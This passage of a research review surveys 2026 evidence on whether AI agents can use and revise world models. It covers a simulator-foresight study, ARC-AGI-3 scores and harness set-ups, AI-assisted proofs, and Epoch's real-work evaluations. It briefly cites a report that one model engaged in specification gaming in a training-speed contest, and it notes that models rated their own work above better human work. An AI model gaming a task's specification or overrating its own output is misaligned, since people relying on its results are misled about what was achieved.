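ways to choose the moves between states and decide which states accept. That is 5,832 for three states and about 10<sup>23</sup> for ten, so an agent has to plan its questions well.

The agents' performance fell sharply as the machines got larger. Reasoning models did much better than other models, but they still made repeated mistakes when planning their questions, combining the answers and constructing hypotheses. Classic algorithms for the same problem were far more reliable and efficient. A lack of motive is unlikely to explain the agents' poor performance, because finding the right model was the whole task and the agent could find out at any time that its model was wrong. The test is also easier than discovering the tide in one respect, because the answer is always a finite automaton, so the agent never needs a new kind of concept.

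### A correct model that agents used badly

If modelling and acting are kept separate, an agent has to make good use of a model it did not build. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this. They used nine AI models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, the most capable being GPT-5. The agents did four interactive tasks, including FrozenLake, where one wrong step can drop the player through a hole in the ice, and Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes to marked squares and a box pushed against a wall may get stuck.

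Before making a move, an agent could try it in an exact copy of the environment. The copy's predictions were always correct, and mistakes there did no harm. Each trial used up one of a limited number of steps, but an agent that chose its trials sensibly should still have gained from them.

With the simulator available, the average success rate fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose slightly for two. GPT-5's average rose from 47% to 48%, while Llama-4-Maverick's fell from 35% to 27%. Failure to use the simulator does not fully explain the poor results, because Maverick used it in over 99% of cases, compared with 21% for GPT-5. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate every action before taking it, average performance fell further on all four tasks.

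GPT-5's success rate on FrozenLake rose from 77% to 89%, so good foresight was possible. More often, agents kept replanning without making progress, or misread the simulator's output. In a separate set of questions about pictures, agents had a video generator instead of the simulator, and they tended to use it to try to confirm a guess. If the guess was wrong, a plausible video could make the agent more confident in it. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several rival hypotheses and choose the one that best matches what they observe.

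This experiment tested how agents use a correct model, so it doesn't show whether they repair a wrong one. But it is a warning for plans like LawZero's, because an honest predictor will not improve an agent's decisions if the agent queries it only to confirm what the agent already believes.

### ARC-AGI-3 during 2026

Much better evidence about the newest systems comes from ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions on which researchers tested OPINE-World. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that these two leading models of the time scored below 1%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reviewed 160 records of their play. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but did not work out a general rule from it. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves on ideas borrowed from them.

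One of these records closely resembles the case of the ferry agent that believed in red flags. Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of a game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this error, and winning made the belief look right. The second level depended on the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept a version of its false belief and never recovered.

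Scores then rose rapidly, according to ARC Prize's *Results* and its reports on individual models:

| 2026 | Model | Score | Test set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | Standard |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not stated |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Keeps hidden reasoning |
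| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The two September scores come from the same model in different set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% in this second set-up, even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Some of the apparent inability to learn from mistakes may therefore be due to forgetting.

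The set-up also affects comparisons over time. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different set-ups. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet of ARC Prize in effect conceded that the earlier test had put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage. But even within the standard set-up, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. Between those two results, Claude Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

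Astra's play includes clear examples of model revision. In one maze game, where it could write and run code, it began with a program for navigation. It later added one program with rules for combat and another for guards on patrol, and it used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Its model thus came to include kinds of objects and events that the first version had left out. In the set-up that kept its reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

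The May 2026 diagnosis therefore no longer describes the best models, although it may still describe cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which was released in October and scored 2.8%. AutumnBench's results come from models more than a year older than GPT-6.2, and the newest models would probably do much better in its predictable worlds. ARC-AGI-3 gives less reason to expect the same improvement in the 17 AutumnBench worlds that involve chance, because ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

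Some harder games were still largely unsolved in August 2026. Import AI (2026) described a benchmark of discovery games with seven tiers of difficulty, where only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 could complete anything in the top tier. Those models have since had stronger successors.

### Proofs of famous problems

In mathematics, AI systems have done much more than learn rules that someone else invented. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution proves that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November, a proof made with AI also settled the Riemann hypothesis.

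These results are strong evidence against the claim that a system trained on testable objectives cannot produce new ideas. Deutsch is right that nobody could find such proofs by trying every possibility, so the agents must have had some way of coming up with promising ones. It is disputed how much of the Navier–Stokes idea was theirs. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. But the evidence against the claim now includes more than one proof.

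It is less clear that the proofs involve revising a theory of the world. A proof takes its axioms as given, and a computer can check every step, so in that sense the agents were searching within a formal theory. The search can still require new concepts, because a hard proof may depend on a definition or construction that nobody had thought of, but it cannot reveal that the theory is false. The Navier–Stokes proof shows what follows from the equations, not whether water obeys them. A physicist might take infinite speeds as a hint that the equations leave something out, but would need evidence about real fluids to find out what. Similarly, an agent could prove every consequence of the tideless model of the harbour without learning that there are tides.

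Machine-learning research falls between mathematics and the harbour, since ideas have to be tested by experiment, but the experiments can be quick and easy to score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, such as training length, whereas Fable introduced new ideas. This again suggests that the ability to produce new ideas grew during 2026, at least where an experiment can quickly show which ideas work.

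### First attempts in research

Most research has no proof checker or running score. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

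On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks in the same month that GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

One likely reason for the difference is that events in a game soon contradict a false theory, whereas a weak research plan can look fine until an expert reads it. A model that rates its own work above better work won't find anything to correct, even if it is willing to revise. The ferry agent that has stopped sailing lacks evidence, but these models had the better work in front of them and misjudged it.

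Epoch's tasks measure the quality of finished work, so they do not directly show whether a model changed any of its theories. A model might rely on its first attempt because it could not improve it, judged that it needed no improvement, or had no instruction to keep going.

### Unable to revise, or without a reason to

Raising the stakes alone would not separate these explanations. As Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues showed, an agent that is certain of a tideless model has no reason to look at the gauge, however large the penalty for being late. A better test would give the agent a log that includes the gauge readings, tell it that its model leaves something out, and reward it for finding the omission. If it then found the tide, it was already able to revise its model but had lacked a reason to. If it failed, the researchers could tell it that the gauge matters. If it still forecast 50% for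 every crossing after that, it would be unable to use the new idea.

By this standard, the failures on AutumnBench and with the hidden automata look more like inability, because the agents had evidence that their models were wrong and were scored on getting the answer right. GPT-6 Astra's lower score in the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up seems to have more to do with memory than with either explanation.

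*Agentic Cognitive Depth* proposes some tests of this kind but does not run them. Researchers would insert different types of error into an agent's tool results and see whether it responds differently to each type and changes its plan, or simply tries the same thing again. The paper also cites evidence that language models' stated confidence tends to match whether they are right, but that models may still fail to use such signals when choosing what to do. Better error detection would not help such an agent much, because it can detect a problem without acting on it.

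Telling an agent to use a better method has had mixed results. When Qian and colleagues rewrote their prompt to favour the simulator, GPT-4o's use of it on a robot-arm task rose only from 12.9% to 13.7%, and GPT-5's fell from 7.4% to 7.2%.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) had more success with instructions that came with a way to check the model. The study compared four versions of a coding agent on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The first version described the game's rules in words. The second also had to write them as a working program, and the third received extra prompts to simplify that program. The fourth also had to make the program reproduce every recorded observation exactly, using tools that showed any mismatch.

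The version with exact checks always scored highest with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort, though sometimes only narrowly and at a much higher cost. With GPT-5.5, the agent that used only words did better than the one that had to write a program without these checks, so writing a program was not enough by itself. The checking tools came with ready-made templates, which may explain part of their advantage. OPINE-World's large gains also came with checks of this kind. A model may find it easier to act on a definite mismatch than on a general instruction to reconsider.

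More capable models seem to need less of this help. Using a stronger model or a higher effort setting often improved Rodionov's scores more than changing the instructions did. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the agent that used only words completed every level, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. However, the public games are older than that model, so it could have encountered them in training.

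In these studies, researchers have tried training aimed at the problem only on a small scale. Qian and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 531 records of successful runs in which agents used a simulator. The model then used the simulator about 13% more, and its success rate on FrozenLake rose from 45% to 48%. Its accuracy on a type of question absent from the training data fell from 54% to 53%. The much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from new generations of models. It is unclear from the scores whether developers trained these models specifically to revise their theories or whether that ability came with greater general capability.
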